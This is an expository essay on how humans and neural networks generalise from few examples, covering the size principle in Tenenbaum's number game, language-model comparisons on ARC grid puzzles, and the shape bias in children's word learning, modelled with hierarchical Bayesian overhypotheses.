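Goodman's riddle showed that what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. For a network, the vocabulary includes how its inputs are coded as numbers. The small fruit network coded green and long as 0. If they are coded as −1 instead, with everything else unchanged, a green long fruit gets exactly the opposite score to a red round one, and a green round fruit gets the opposite score to a red long one. Among random weights that fit the four labelled fruits, half now give "red" and half give "round". "Red or round", previously the most common concept, is now impossible. Most people would regard the two codings as the same description of the fruit.

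The complexity measures in the Boolean experiments raise the same issue. Consider the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its seven inputs are 1. A person can state the rule in a few words, and a short computer program can compute it. But changing any single input changes the output, so the function is as complex as possible by measures based on sensitivity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random networks are less likely to produce more sensitive functions, so we should not expect them to produce this one often. This is consistent with their upper bound, which rules out complex functions being common but allows simple functions to be rare.

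How short a description is for a learner depends on what the learner already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest replacing simplicity with accessibility, meaning how much one has to add to the information one already has. The words "text of *Hamlet*" fully describe the play to somebody who knows it by heart or owns a copy, but are useless to anybody else. Similarly, "coin" is a short description for a person who has handled money and seen coins in other games. The CoinRun agent started with random weights and saw coloured pixels, so "keep going right" may well be the shorter description for it.

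*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems such as vision, which took evolution millions of years and engineers decades, are unlikely to have trivial solutions. If a low-capacity network can sort the training images correctly, it has probably found a superficial feature that happens to go with the labels. The paper therefore uses such a network to detect shortcuts, treating its success as a reason to distrust the dataset.

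## Number sets and grid puzzles: guessing a rule from a few examples

In the number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, a player sees a few whole numbers between 1 and 100 that a computer program has supposedly produced by following a rule. The player then judges which other numbers the program would produce. Players never see a number that breaks the rule, so many rules still fit the examples at the end of the game, and players' answers show which of these they favour.

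Any four numbers from 1 to 100 fit 2⁹⁶ concepts, or about 8 × 10²⁸, yet people's guesses are far from random. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues explain in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) that people who see 2, 16 and 4 tend to favour "powers of two" over "even numbers", although both rules fit.

### Why "powers of two" beats "even numbers"

Suppose the program produces 16, 8, 2 and 64. If it picks at random from the 50 even numbers, the chance of this particular sequence is (1/50)⁴. If it picks from the six powers of two between 2 and 64, the chance is (1/6)⁴. The sequence is therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times likelier under "powers of two". (Padmanabhan and colleagues also count 1 as a power of two, which lowers the ratio to about 2,600.)

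In general, if a concept h has |h| members and the examples X are n random draws from it, then

P(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise. This is the size principle. Smaller concepts gain on larger ones, and the gain grows exponentially with the number of examples.

| Concept | Members | Chance of 16, 8, 2, 64 | Compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | about 4,800 times lower |
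| powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | the same |
| powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | about 2 times higher |
| only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 | about 5 times higher |

The last two rows show that size alone can't explain what people do. "Powers of two except 32" fits the examples better than "powers of two" by (6/5)⁴, or about 2 to 1, and a list of the four examples fits even better. A learner that used only size would always choose the list and never generalise.

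"Powers of two except 32" loses to "powers of two" only because its prior is lower. If a learner starts out giving "powers of two" a thousand times as much weight, that concept is still favored by about 480 to 1 after the four examples. After 38 draws without a 32, the learner would favor "powers of two except 32" instead. That seems reasonable, since a program drawing from all six powers would miss 32 that many times in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

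### When the size principle holds

The fruit learner gained nothing from a thousand more red round apples because it did not treat them as a sample from the category. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum assumes that the examples are a random sample from the concept.

This assumption is reasonable in the number game because the program produces the examples, but it would not be if the player chose them. If a player asks about 16, 8, 2 and 64 and the program answers yes each time, the examples are all powers of two only because the player chose them, so that pattern is not evidence about the program's rule. Every concept that contains the four numbers then gets a likelihood of 1, and the learner can choose among them only by their prior probabilities. Tenenbaum calls a learner that always reasons this way "weak Bayes".

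A learner that mistakes random draws for somebody's arbitrary choices wastes evidence. The opposite mistake makes it confident in a concept that may be much too narrow.

### Averaging over concepts

The fruit learner judged a new fruit by adding up the weights of the concepts that included it, a method known as hypothesis averaging. In the number game, this method's judgments change as examples accumulate. Suppose a learner considers only "even numbers" and "powers of two" and starts with equal weights. After seeing 16 alone, it gives "even numbers" a weight of 6/56, and so assigns an 11% chance that 10 belongs. After all four examples, the chance is about 0.02%. A learner that used only the concept with the most weight would reject 10 outright both times, and its answers wouldn't show that the evidence against 10 had grown.

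People also use concepts that are hardly rules, such as "numbers around 16". Models of the number game usually represent these with the 5,050 intervals of consecutive whole numbers between 1 and 100. If the example is 16, averaging over the intervals makes 17 a better guess than 60, because every interval that contains both 16 and 60 also contains 17. The probability the model gives a number after one example therefore falls gradually with its distance from that example. After several examples, a single rule may have nearly all the probability, and the model's answers become a clear yes or no. The same calculation produces both judgments that look based on similarity and judgments that look based on rules.

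Tenenbaum tested the size principle combined with averaging on a simpler problem. Six people saw dots on a screen, each representing a healthy combination of cholesterol and insulin levels, and drew the rectangle they thought contained all healthy levels. He varied the number of dots, from 2 to 50, and how widely they were spread.

If a learner has no expectation about the size of the rectangle, the model gives a simple formula. Let n dots span a range r along one dimension. A point that lies a distance d beyond the dots in that direction belongs to the concept with probability

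1/(1 + d/r)ⁿ⁻¹.

The natural place for the boundary is where this probability falls to one half. That point is r beyond the dots when there are two, 0.41r when there are three, and 0.08r when there are ten. People likewise left wider margins when the dots were more spread out and narrower ones when there were more dots. A learner that always draws the smallest rectangle would leave no margin, and weak Bayes predicts the same margin every time. The formula predicts that margins grow in proportion to the spread, but people's margins did not grow that way when there were few dots. A prior that expected rectangles of about 5 units, on a screen 24 units wide, gave an excellent fit.

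### People and o1-mini in the number game

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared people's answers in the number game with those of o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. The human answers came from a public dataset with 255 example sets of one to four numbers. For each set, the researchers asked o1-mini about all 100 possible numbers ten times and averaged the answers.

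They compared both with a Bayesian model that used the size principle and averaging, and that split its prior evenly between rules and intervals. Divergence ranges from 0, when two patterns of answers are identical, to a maximum of 1. The average divergence from the Bayesian model was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini.

The difference was largest with only one example. People who saw a single number accepted some of its neighbours and some numbers that shared a rule with it, such as other multiples of 5. When shown 10, 15 or 43 alone, o1-mini accepted only that number. Its answers came closer to the Bayesian model's as it saw more examples, and with four it did about as well as people.

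Bazigaran and Sohn then fitted the split of the prior between rules and intervals. The best fit put 0.9 of the prior on rules for people's answers and all of it for o1-mini's. The researchers conclude that people use rules and similarity flexibly while the model relies more on rules. The model may well rely more on rules than people do, but the two values are close, and by this estimate people also strongly prefer rules.

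A preference for rules also can't explain the failure with one example. Given the example 10, a learner that considered only rules would generalize to 20 and 30, or to other even numbers. To find a better explanation, Bazigaran and Sohn removed parts of the Bayesian model one at a time.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, prior split evenly | 0.36 | 0.56 |
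| Full model, best fit | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Picks the single most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Picks the concept with the highest likelihood, ignoring the prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version that ignores the prior fits o1-mini best. The smallest concept containing 10 is the interval with only 10 in it, so this version, like o1-mini, doesn't generalise from one example. It behaves like a learner that prefers "only 2, 8, 16 and 64" to "powers of two".

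Averaging clearly matters for people, since the model fits the human data much worse without it. The evidence for the size principle is weaker. Removing it gave a slightly better fit than the evenly split model, but a worse fit than the best version of the full model. However, Padmanabhan and colleagues, who used the same human data, found that people favoured the smallest fitting concept more strongly as the number of examples grew, as the size principle predicts.

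The comparison itself also calls for caution. The human figures average over at least nine people per question, so a gradual slope may partly reflect disagreement among people who are each quite sure. Ten runs of one model leave less room for such disagreement. The prompt also encouraged a plain yes or no, and a model that answers yes only when a yes is fairly probable could reject 20 after seeing 10 even if "multiples of 10" was among its candidate rules.

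o1-mini also does not represent language models in general. Bazigaran and Sohn report that DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the given examples, and that Llama-3-8B, at its most predictable setting, often accepted either nearly every number or none. They call for tests of more recent models, but none seem to have appeared yet. These results describe models from 2024, and language models' abilities have changed a great deal since.

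### Suspicious coincidences

If a program picks from all even numbers, producing only powers of two would be a suspicious coincidence. Padmanabhan and colleagues give another example: Austin, Dallas and Houston. All three are in the United States, but most people would guess that the category is Texan cities, because a random selection of American cities would seldom include only Texan ones.

They tested five language models, of which GPT-4o was the most capable, on 146 of the number sets and 181 sets of well-known cities. Each set fitted at least two of the categories they had listed, such as "ends in 3" and "odd". They checked how well a model's yes and no answers matched the smallest category that fitted the set, and whether the match improved as the set grew.

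When given the same plain question as people, the models showed no strong effect. Most did no better than random answers, and GPT-4o improved only slightly with three or four examples. One reason is that the models accepted far too many numbers. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of them, while people accepted 24%.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Padmanabhan and colleagues began one version with a list of each number's properties, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square, a perfect cube and a power of two, GPT-4o's answers followed people's closely. Given 93, 43, 83 and 53, it strongly favoured "ends in 3" over "odd", as people do. The size principle favours "ends in 3" by (50/10)⁴, or 625 to 1. Worked examples that included reasoning about such properties also helped GPT-4o, though smaller models improved less consistently or not at all.

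GPT-4o identified these properties almost perfectly when asked about them directly, but it did not use them in the plain version of the game. Whether a feature is available to the model may therefore depend on the prompt as well as on training.

At most, the improvement suggests that GPT-4o can weigh concepts much as people do once someone tells it which ones to consider. It doesn't show that GPT-4o has a human prior, because the list of properties had already excluded many concepts that a prior would have to rule out. The list included "ends in 3" and "power of two" but not "power of two except 32", and it came from the same set of categories that the researchers used to score the answers. People considered the right kinds of concept without a list.

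### Grid puzzles and the rules behind correct answers

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019, poses a similar problem with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles around knowledge he considers close to innate in people, such as the ideas of objects, number and basic spatial relations, and around a preference for simple combinations of these. The "correct" answer is thus the one a human prior favours, though other rules may fit the examples just as well.

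ConceptARC, a 2023 collection by Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell, has easier puzzles on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported a large gap between people and GPT-4 at the time.

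By 2025 the best model had caught up with people on accuracy when it received the grids as text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three reasoning models and asked each to state its rule as well as produce the grid. They compared the results with unpublished answers from the original human study. They sorted the rules by hand into three groups: rules that captured the intended idea, rules that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and rules that didn't fit them.

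| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct answers only. About a fifth of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini rested on unintended rules, as did about a tenth of Claude's. For people the share was 3.2%, or 3.9% if we leave out the rules that nobody could classify. The number of unclassified rules is a weakness, because if all of them were unintended, the human share would be 22%, about the same as o3's. That seems very unlikely, but the data can't exclude it.

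An unintended rule can still give the right answer. In one puzzle, the examples are rows of colours and the intended answer is the colour in the middle. Claude instead took the colours that occur least often, sorted them by code number and chose the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fits all the examples and happens to give the right answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, several shapes overlap and the task is to find the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. Covered shapes tend to have gaps, so this rule fits the examples, and it would also have given the right answer on the puzzle's other test grids.

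Accuracy can reveal such a rule only if a test grid separates it from the intended one, such as a stack in which the bottom shape is not the sparsest. None of the three test grids for that puzzle did this. Some puzzles also have so few plausible outputs that a solver can be right by luck. In one, the answer had to be a line either at the top or on the right, so a rule that missed the intended concept would still succeed about half the time.

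Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. In nearly 30% of its wrong answers, Claude stated the intended rule but failed to apply it. When given images instead of text, o3 produced 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them.

Stated rules are only indirect evidence, since a model may state a rule that it didn't use, even if the rule fits its answer. They are still reasonable evidence, because Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the grids in over 90% of cases. On a sample of 48 test grids, each model gave the same kind of rule in all three of its attempts only about 55% of the time, although the overall share of each kind stayed stable. The table therefore describes general tendencies, not a settled concept for each puzzle.

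### Colours as numbers

Many of the unintended rules used features that people never saw. The models received each grid as rows of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, while people saw pictures. Which rules look simple depends on how the grids are described, as with Goodman's grue. Digits have an order and can be odd or even, so "recolour using the largest number" is a short rule for the models, but people looking at the pictures would need an arbitrary ranking of the colours to apply it.

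People's rules mentioned things like objects, shapes and lines more often, whereas the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. The input may be partly responsible, so this difference doesn't show that models lack the human idea of an object. People who had to work from digits might take some of the same shortcuts, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Their main point still holds, because earlier claims that models reason about ARC as people do relied on scores from this same text format, and the stated rules show that those scores don't justify the claims.

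In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". On the original ARC puzzles, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The puzzles were otherwise the same, and the choice of symbols should not matter to a solver that has found the intended rule. They think that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the digits. This is plausible, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for the model to process, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

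### Scores in 2026

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) notes that models now score close to the maximum on the original puzzles, since renamed ARC-AGI-1. It therefore tests whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. The study covers five leading models and 400 of these puzzles, with five further tasks for each puzzle. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

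The models produced the right output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five further tasks for only 21% to 58%. Individual models dropped by 25 to 52 percentage points. Some of the drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. But the models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on output grids, yet it passed all five tasks nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

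*PotARCin* provides evidence that models' failures on these tasks mostly don't come from consistently applying an unintended rule. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another task, the answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. A model can evidently state the right rule in one setting and fail to use it in another, much as GPT-4o failed to use what it knew about numbers.

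More test grids per puzzle would make it harder to succeed with an unintended rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator for such puzzles and made 1,600 new ones, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The best of the models they tested, all of which have downloadable weights, was Qwen3.5-27B. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. With one test grid per puzzle, it would have scored about 63%.

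The model may have had the wrong rule less often than the low figure for all ten grids suggests. A solver that always found the right rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would complete only 60% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues did not sort the stated rules by hand, so it isn't clear how many failures were slips and how many came from rules that worked on only some grids.

Mondorf and colleagues also measured how often Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations were more similar for two puzzles with the same label than for two with different labels, where chance would give 50%. In the middle layers, the figure reached 73% for labels that describe the operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and about 65% for ConceptARC's own concepts. People may group a puzzle about removing objects inside a box with one about recolouring them, because both involve "inside". The model's representations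 reflect the removing and recolouring more strongly than the shared concept. Mondorf and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the model relies on these representations when it solves a puzzle.

Their clearest evidence about what changes a learner's choice comes from a much smaller network, which they trained from scratch on the puzzles' examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, the same kind of network solved all ten in 58%, more than any of the large pretrained models did with three. When the network gets more than the three examples people usually get, it needs less help from a prior, because the extra examples can rule out many of the partial rules and shortcuts that fit the first three.

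## Object names: how children come to generalise by shape

A child learning a new word often gets only one example of it. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the resulting problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A traveller who doesn't know the local language sees a speaker point at a passing rabbit and say "Gavagai!" The word could mean the whole rabbit, its tail, its colour, its softness, or even a tail on green grass. Pointing at more rabbits may not help, because every rabbit has a tail.

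In *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, Kemp (2008) describes a child whose mother points at a bird and says "swan". The word could mean the beak, anything white or any creature with a long neck. Yet children often grasp a word's meaning from one labelled example, so psychologists have looked for the biases that children bring to the task. One proposal is that children expect a new word to name a whole object, not a part or a property. That rules out the beak, but it doesn't determine which other objects share the name.

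### The dax test

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published the classic experiment on this question in 1988. According to Scientific American, a researcher taught children the name "dax" for a wooden toy and then showed them seven others. Some had the same shape as the dax but a different size, some were cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some matched it in size and texture but not in shape. The researcher held up one toy and asked whether it was a dax, or held up two and asked which was.

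The single dax fits "things of this shape", "things of this size" and "things of this material" equally well, and the other toys test which of these concepts people apply. Two- and three-year-olds and adults extended the name to toys of the same shape, whatever their size or texture, according to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

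Later research supports the basic finding. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a pre-registered meta-analysis of 71 studies, found a robust overall effect but noted that studies of English-speaking children dominate the literature. *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, a review of three decades of work, adds that the bias predicts how fast a child's vocabulary will grow. But this doesn't show whether the bias helps children learn words or whether learning words produces the bias.

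### Teaching the bias to 17-month-olds

In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tried to train a shape bias. They chose 17-month-olds because children that young do not yet consistently extend names by shape.

Eight children came to weekly play sessions for seven weeks and learned four made-up names, "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each name applied to two objects with the same shape but different sizes, colours and textures. The child, a parent and the experimenter played with each pair for five minutes, and the experimenter named each object at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter showed the child a differently shaped object that matched one of the pair in colour and the other in texture, and said that it did not have the pair's name. So the examples ruled out colour and texture as the meaning of these four names.

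In the eighth week, the experimenter held up a familiar zup and asked for another one. The child chose among three new objects, one matching the zup only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. In the ninth week, the name, the object and all three choices were new. For example, the child had seen only one "teema", and what the child had learned about zups did not directly determine whether "teema" referred to a shape, a colour or a texture.

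A second experiment used slightly shorter training and three new groups of eight children. One group followed the original procedure. Another played with the same pairs, but the experimenter never named them and said only things like "here is one, here is another". For the third group, the researchers re-paired the same eight objects so that two names went with a colour and two with a texture.

| Training | Trained categories: chose the match on the trained feature | New names: chose the shape match |
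|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: names for shape categories | 88% | 70% |
| Experiment 1: no training | 36% (shape match) | 34% |
| Experiment 2: names for shape categories | 66% | 65% |
| Experiment 2: shape categories without names | 62% | 32% |
| Experiment 2: names for colour and texture categories | 67% | 34% |

A child choosing at random would pick each match 33% of the time. Every trained group learned what its own categories had in common, but only the children who had heard names for shape categories extended *new* names by shape. The last group is an especially good control because its children handled the same objects and heard as much naming as the shape-trained children.

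The training also seemed to speed up word learning at home. In the first experiment, trained children gained an average of 41.4 object names over eight weeks, according to their parents' checklists, and untrained children gained 13.8. The two groups didn't differ in how many other words they learned. The second experiment makes it less likely that the difference arose because parents watched the training and practised naming at home. Parents in all three groups came to the laboratory every week, yet the children who learned names for shape categories gained object names faster. They were ahead of the colour and texture group by the fifth session and the no-name group by the seventh.

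This is a remarkable effect for four invented words, and groups of eight and parents' reports are not enough to establish it. The categories also followed shape more strictly than real nouns do. In *Autistic Children Learn the Shape Bias for Object Labels*, Belluck, Nguyen and colleagues later taught the bias to a small group of autistic children. The children chose by shape more often, but the researchers found no evidence of a larger vocabulary. The 95% interval for the change in vocabulary ran from −59 to 27, so the study was unlikely to detect a moderate gain.

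### Overhypotheses and bags of marbles

The trained children had apparently learned something about object names in general, beyond the meanings of four words. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, call this kind of knowledge an overhypothesis, a term they take from Goodman. An overhypothesis is a learned expectation about what kind of feature defines categories in general, such as shape for objects.

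Goodman's own example involved bags of marbles. Suppose someone empties several bags, finds that some hold only blue marbles and others only red ones, and then draws one blue marble from a new bag. A single marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of the bag, but because each earlier bag held only one colour, it is reasonable to expect the others to be blue too.

Kemp and colleagues turn this into a model with several levels. Let θ be the share of blue marbles in a bag. The model assumes that θ varies from bag to bag according to a Dirichlet distribution, which for two equally common colours has the density

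p(θ) ∝ θ^(α/2 − 1) × (1 − θ)^(α/2 − 1).

The number α, the concentration, controls how mixed the bags are. If α is small, most bags hold nearly all one colour. If α is large, most are close to half and half. Drawing one blue marble multiplies the density by θ, and the average of θ under the new density is the chance that the next marble is blue:

P(next is blue | one blue) = (1 + α/2)/(1 + α).

This is 1.05/1.1 ≈ 0.95 when α = 0.1, and 6/11 ≈ 0.55 when α = 10. We can think of α as the number of imaginary marbles the learner has already drawn from the bag, half of each colour. One real marble therefore changes the prediction a lot when α is 0.1 and only a little when α is 10.

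The learner can also infer α from earlier bags. Suppose it starts by considering α = 0.1 and α = 10 equally likely. After drawing one blue marble from a new bag, it expects another with probability 0.75, the average of the two predictions. Suppose instead that it first draws two marbles from each of four other bags, and every pair matches. By the same formula, a pair matches with probability of about 0.95 if α = 0.1 and 0.55 if α = 10, so each matching pair is 1.75 times as likely under α = 0.1. Together, the four pairs make α = 0.1 about 9.4 (1.75⁴) times as probable as α = 10. When the learner then draws one blue marble from a fifth bag, it expects another with probability 0.92.

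If all four pairs had been mixed, they would have favoured α = 10 by 10,000 to 1, and the learner would have expected another blue marble with probability 0.55. The evidence from the fifth bag is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from a bias that the learner acquired from other bags.

Kemp and colleagues let α take any positive value and also let the model learn how common each colour is. After 20 bags that each held marbles of only one colour, and one marble from a new bag, the model predicted that 99% of the marbles in the new bag would be the same colour as that one. A version with α fixed at 1 predicted 75%, and would have done so whatever the earlier bags had contained.

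Adults reason in a similar way. Richard Nisbett and colleagues (1983) asked people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but estimated that far fewer were obese. Many explained that members of a tribe tend to share a skin colour but vary in weight.

### From marbles to shapes

To apply the model to names, we treat each category as a bag and give shape, colour and texture a separate α. Suppose each feature has ten possible values, and the learner has learned α = 0.1 for shape and α = 10 for colour and texture. The chance that a second member of a category repeats the first one's value is (1 + α/10)/(1 + α), and the chance that it has some particular other value is (α/10)/(1 + α). A second teema is therefore 101 times as likely to repeat the first one's shape as to have any particular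 other shape, but only twice as likely to repeat its colour as to have any particular other colour.

When this learner chooses among a shape match, a colour match and a texture match, it favours the shape match over either of the others by 101/2, or about 50 to 1. These α values are invented, and real toddlers are much less consistent. But the calculation shows how a learner can use experience with old categories to choose a concept for a new category after a single example.

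When Kemp and colleagues gave their model the eight objects from the toddlers' training, it preferred the shape match for both trained and new names, and a little more strongly for trained ones, as the children did. The model also helps to explain why two objects per name were enough. In simulations with 64 marbles drawn from uniform bags, its confidence that bags in general are uniform was highest with two marbles from each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it could predict the contents of those bags well but infer little about others. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about α, because a single marble can't show whether a bag is mixed.

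A learner could also draw a narrower lesson from the bags, that each one is either all blue or all red. A green marble from a new bag tests which lesson they learned. Someone who learned that each bag is all one colour will expect more green marbles, while someone who learned the narrower rule won't know what to expect. The toddlers' final test worked the same way, because its shapes had never appeared in training.

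The model passes that test partly because Kemp and colleagues built in the ability to recognise a new shape as a shape and a new colour as a colour. They also had to supply a prior for α. As Ebtekar and colleagues pointed out, experience can't supply all of a learner's bias. Kemp and colleagues accept this limit, and hope to push the built-in assumptions back until they are so simple that nobody would object to them.

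### Learned attention or knowledge of kinds

Researchers disagree about what causes the bias. Smith, Jones and Landau argued in 1996 that naming draws children's attention to shape automatically, much as training can make any cue draw attention. They thought young children's deliberate control of attention was too unreliable to explain how dependably children learn object categories. Others, including the psychologist Paul Bloom, argue that children take names to refer to kinds of thing and rely on shape because it is a good clue to an object's kind.

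The no-name group's results seem to favour the attention account. Those children learned that the training objects went together by shape, but they couldn't connect shape with naming, and they didn't extend new names by shape. Kemp and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish between named and unnamed categories, so it predicts that this group would do as well as the others. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but suggest that the children may not have realised that each pair formed a category. Hearing "here is one, here is another" may have drawn their attention only to the shapes of those particular objects. One could test this by telling children that both objects are the same kind of thing, without naming the objects.

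Other evidence favours the explanation based on knowledge of kinds. Susan Graham and Gil Diesendruck (2010) showed 15-month-olds an object with a hidden property, such as making a sound when tapped. The infants expected the property in other objects of the same shape more than in objects of the same colour or material. They used shape to predict what an object would do, which suggests that shape matters for more than naming.

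Children also apply the bias selectively. Before the age of three, they seem to know that names for solid objects depend on shape and names for substances depend on material. Susan Jones and Linda Smith taught young children to extend names by both shape and texture if the object had eyes, and by shape alone if it didn't. Kemp and colleagues reproduced this selectivity by having the model sort categories into groups, each with its own α values, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Given two examples from each of two solid and two non-solid categories, it learned to extend new names by shape for solids and by material for non-solids.

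This result weakens the contrast between the two accounts, because it shows that a learner can acquire something like knowledge of kinds from statistics alone. There is good evidence that experience shapes the bias. *To Touch or Not to Touch*, Lorenz and Kucker's study of 336 children aged 17 to 30 months, describes attention to shape as dependent on vocabulary size and opportunities to explore objects. Attention to shape also varies between communities. In one comparison, Mandarin-speaking four-year-olds and adults extended names by material where English speakers used shape. The Tsimane' of Bolivia, who have less experience of manufactured objects, show a weaker shape bias than English speakers from an industrialised society.

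It is less clear whether children could learn any other bias just as easily. Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group of young children a shape bias and another a material bias, but only the shape group learned its bias. Either something already favoured shape, or the material group needed more training.

### Small networks with a shape bias

Neural networks can acquire a shape bias without a built-in parameter like α. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained networks on a version of the toddlers' task. Their simplest network had 20 inputs each for shape, colour and texture, and a hidden layer of 30 units. Each shape, colour or texture was a random pattern of zeros and ones, and the network learned to name objects by shape.

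To test new names, they gave the network an object whose patterns were all new, followed by a shape match, a colour match and a texture match. They took the network's choice to be the match whose hidden-layer activity was most similar to the object's. The network chose the shape match 35% of the time before training and 80% of the time after training on three examples in each of four categories. A network trained on images of coloured polygons needed more data, reaching 75% with six examples in each of eight categories.

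These were small amounts of data by the standards of the time. In 2005, Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith had produced the bias with 100 examples in each of ten categories. In 2017, Ritter and colleagues found a shape bias of 68% in a network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1,200 photographs in each of 1,000 categories. That test compared shape only with colour, but networks can also use texture to classify photographs.

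The 60-input network probably transfers to new shapes because connections from the shape inputs grew during training while those from the colour and texture inputs stayed weak. Colour and texture don't help to predict the name, and training penalised large weights. A new shape enters through the same 20 inputs, so it uses the same strong connections. Networks that Feinman and Lake trained on colour categories acquired a colour bias instead, and from less data.

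The input coding also mattered, as it did for the small fruit network. In the image experiment, the researchers gave texture a separate input channel, because even an untrained network favoured shape when they overlaid texture on the colours.

Two objects can also produce similar activity in a hidden layer without the network applying the same name to both. Kemp and colleagues had already raised this objection to Colunga and Smith's network, noting that two things can be similar without belonging to the same category. Feinman and Lake's test shows that training made their networks much more sensitive to shape, but the toddlers who fetched another teema also applied the name to a new object.

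### A language-model test with no example to learn from

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, looked for overhypotheses in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models had 3.4 to 25.6 million weights and learned by predicting the next word in artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing," where "mundi" is a shape, "zeppo" a colour and "frell" a texture. In the main condition, every blicket was mundi, but its colour and texture varied. The text described 32 such categories, with 12 to 16 members each.

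Cacioli then compared the probabilities the models gave to a right and a wrong shape word for each noun. For nouns from training, the right word always had the higher probability. For new nouns, it did 50% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for all three model sizes and for smaller amounts of text. Cacioli concludes that predicting the next word taught the models individual nouns but no overhypothesis.

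However, the main test gave the models no sentences about the new category, "zull", before asking which of two shapes a zull has. A toddler with a perfect shape bias would also have to guess. Similarly, in the marble model, the first marble from a new bag is blue with probability one half whether α is 0.1 or 10, so an overhypothesis becomes useful only once the learner has seen one marble from that bag.

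No learner could be expected to beat chance on this test, so the models' score is almost no evidence of whether they had learned that shape defines categories. The extra controls don't help, because neither a larger model nor more text could have supplied the missing information. Cacioli fitted Kemp and colleagues' Bayesian model to the main text and obtained α = 0.005, which confirms that the text contained the regularity, but that model would also have had to guess on the new nouns.

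Cacioli acknowledges that the main test included no examples and reports a follow-up that included one. After a sentence such as "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", the correct shape word rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 among the models' predictions. It rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a *different* new noun. Cacioli reasonably infers that the sentence made its shape word more likely in general, without teaching the models anything specific about zulls.

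This follow-up has a different flaw, which is that the models could hardly tell the new nouns apart. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is adjusted during training. The new nouns had never appeared in training, so their embeddings were untrained, and the models' internal activity was almost identical for different new nouns, with a similarity of about 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. Whatever a model had learned about shape, it therefore couldn't apply a lesson about zulls to zulls alone.

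A fairer test would use nouns that the model can tell apart and give the model one sentence about an unfamiliar category. It would then measure whether the model is more likely to repeat the shape word than the colour or texture word when describing the next member. The toddlers' test made the same comparison with objects.

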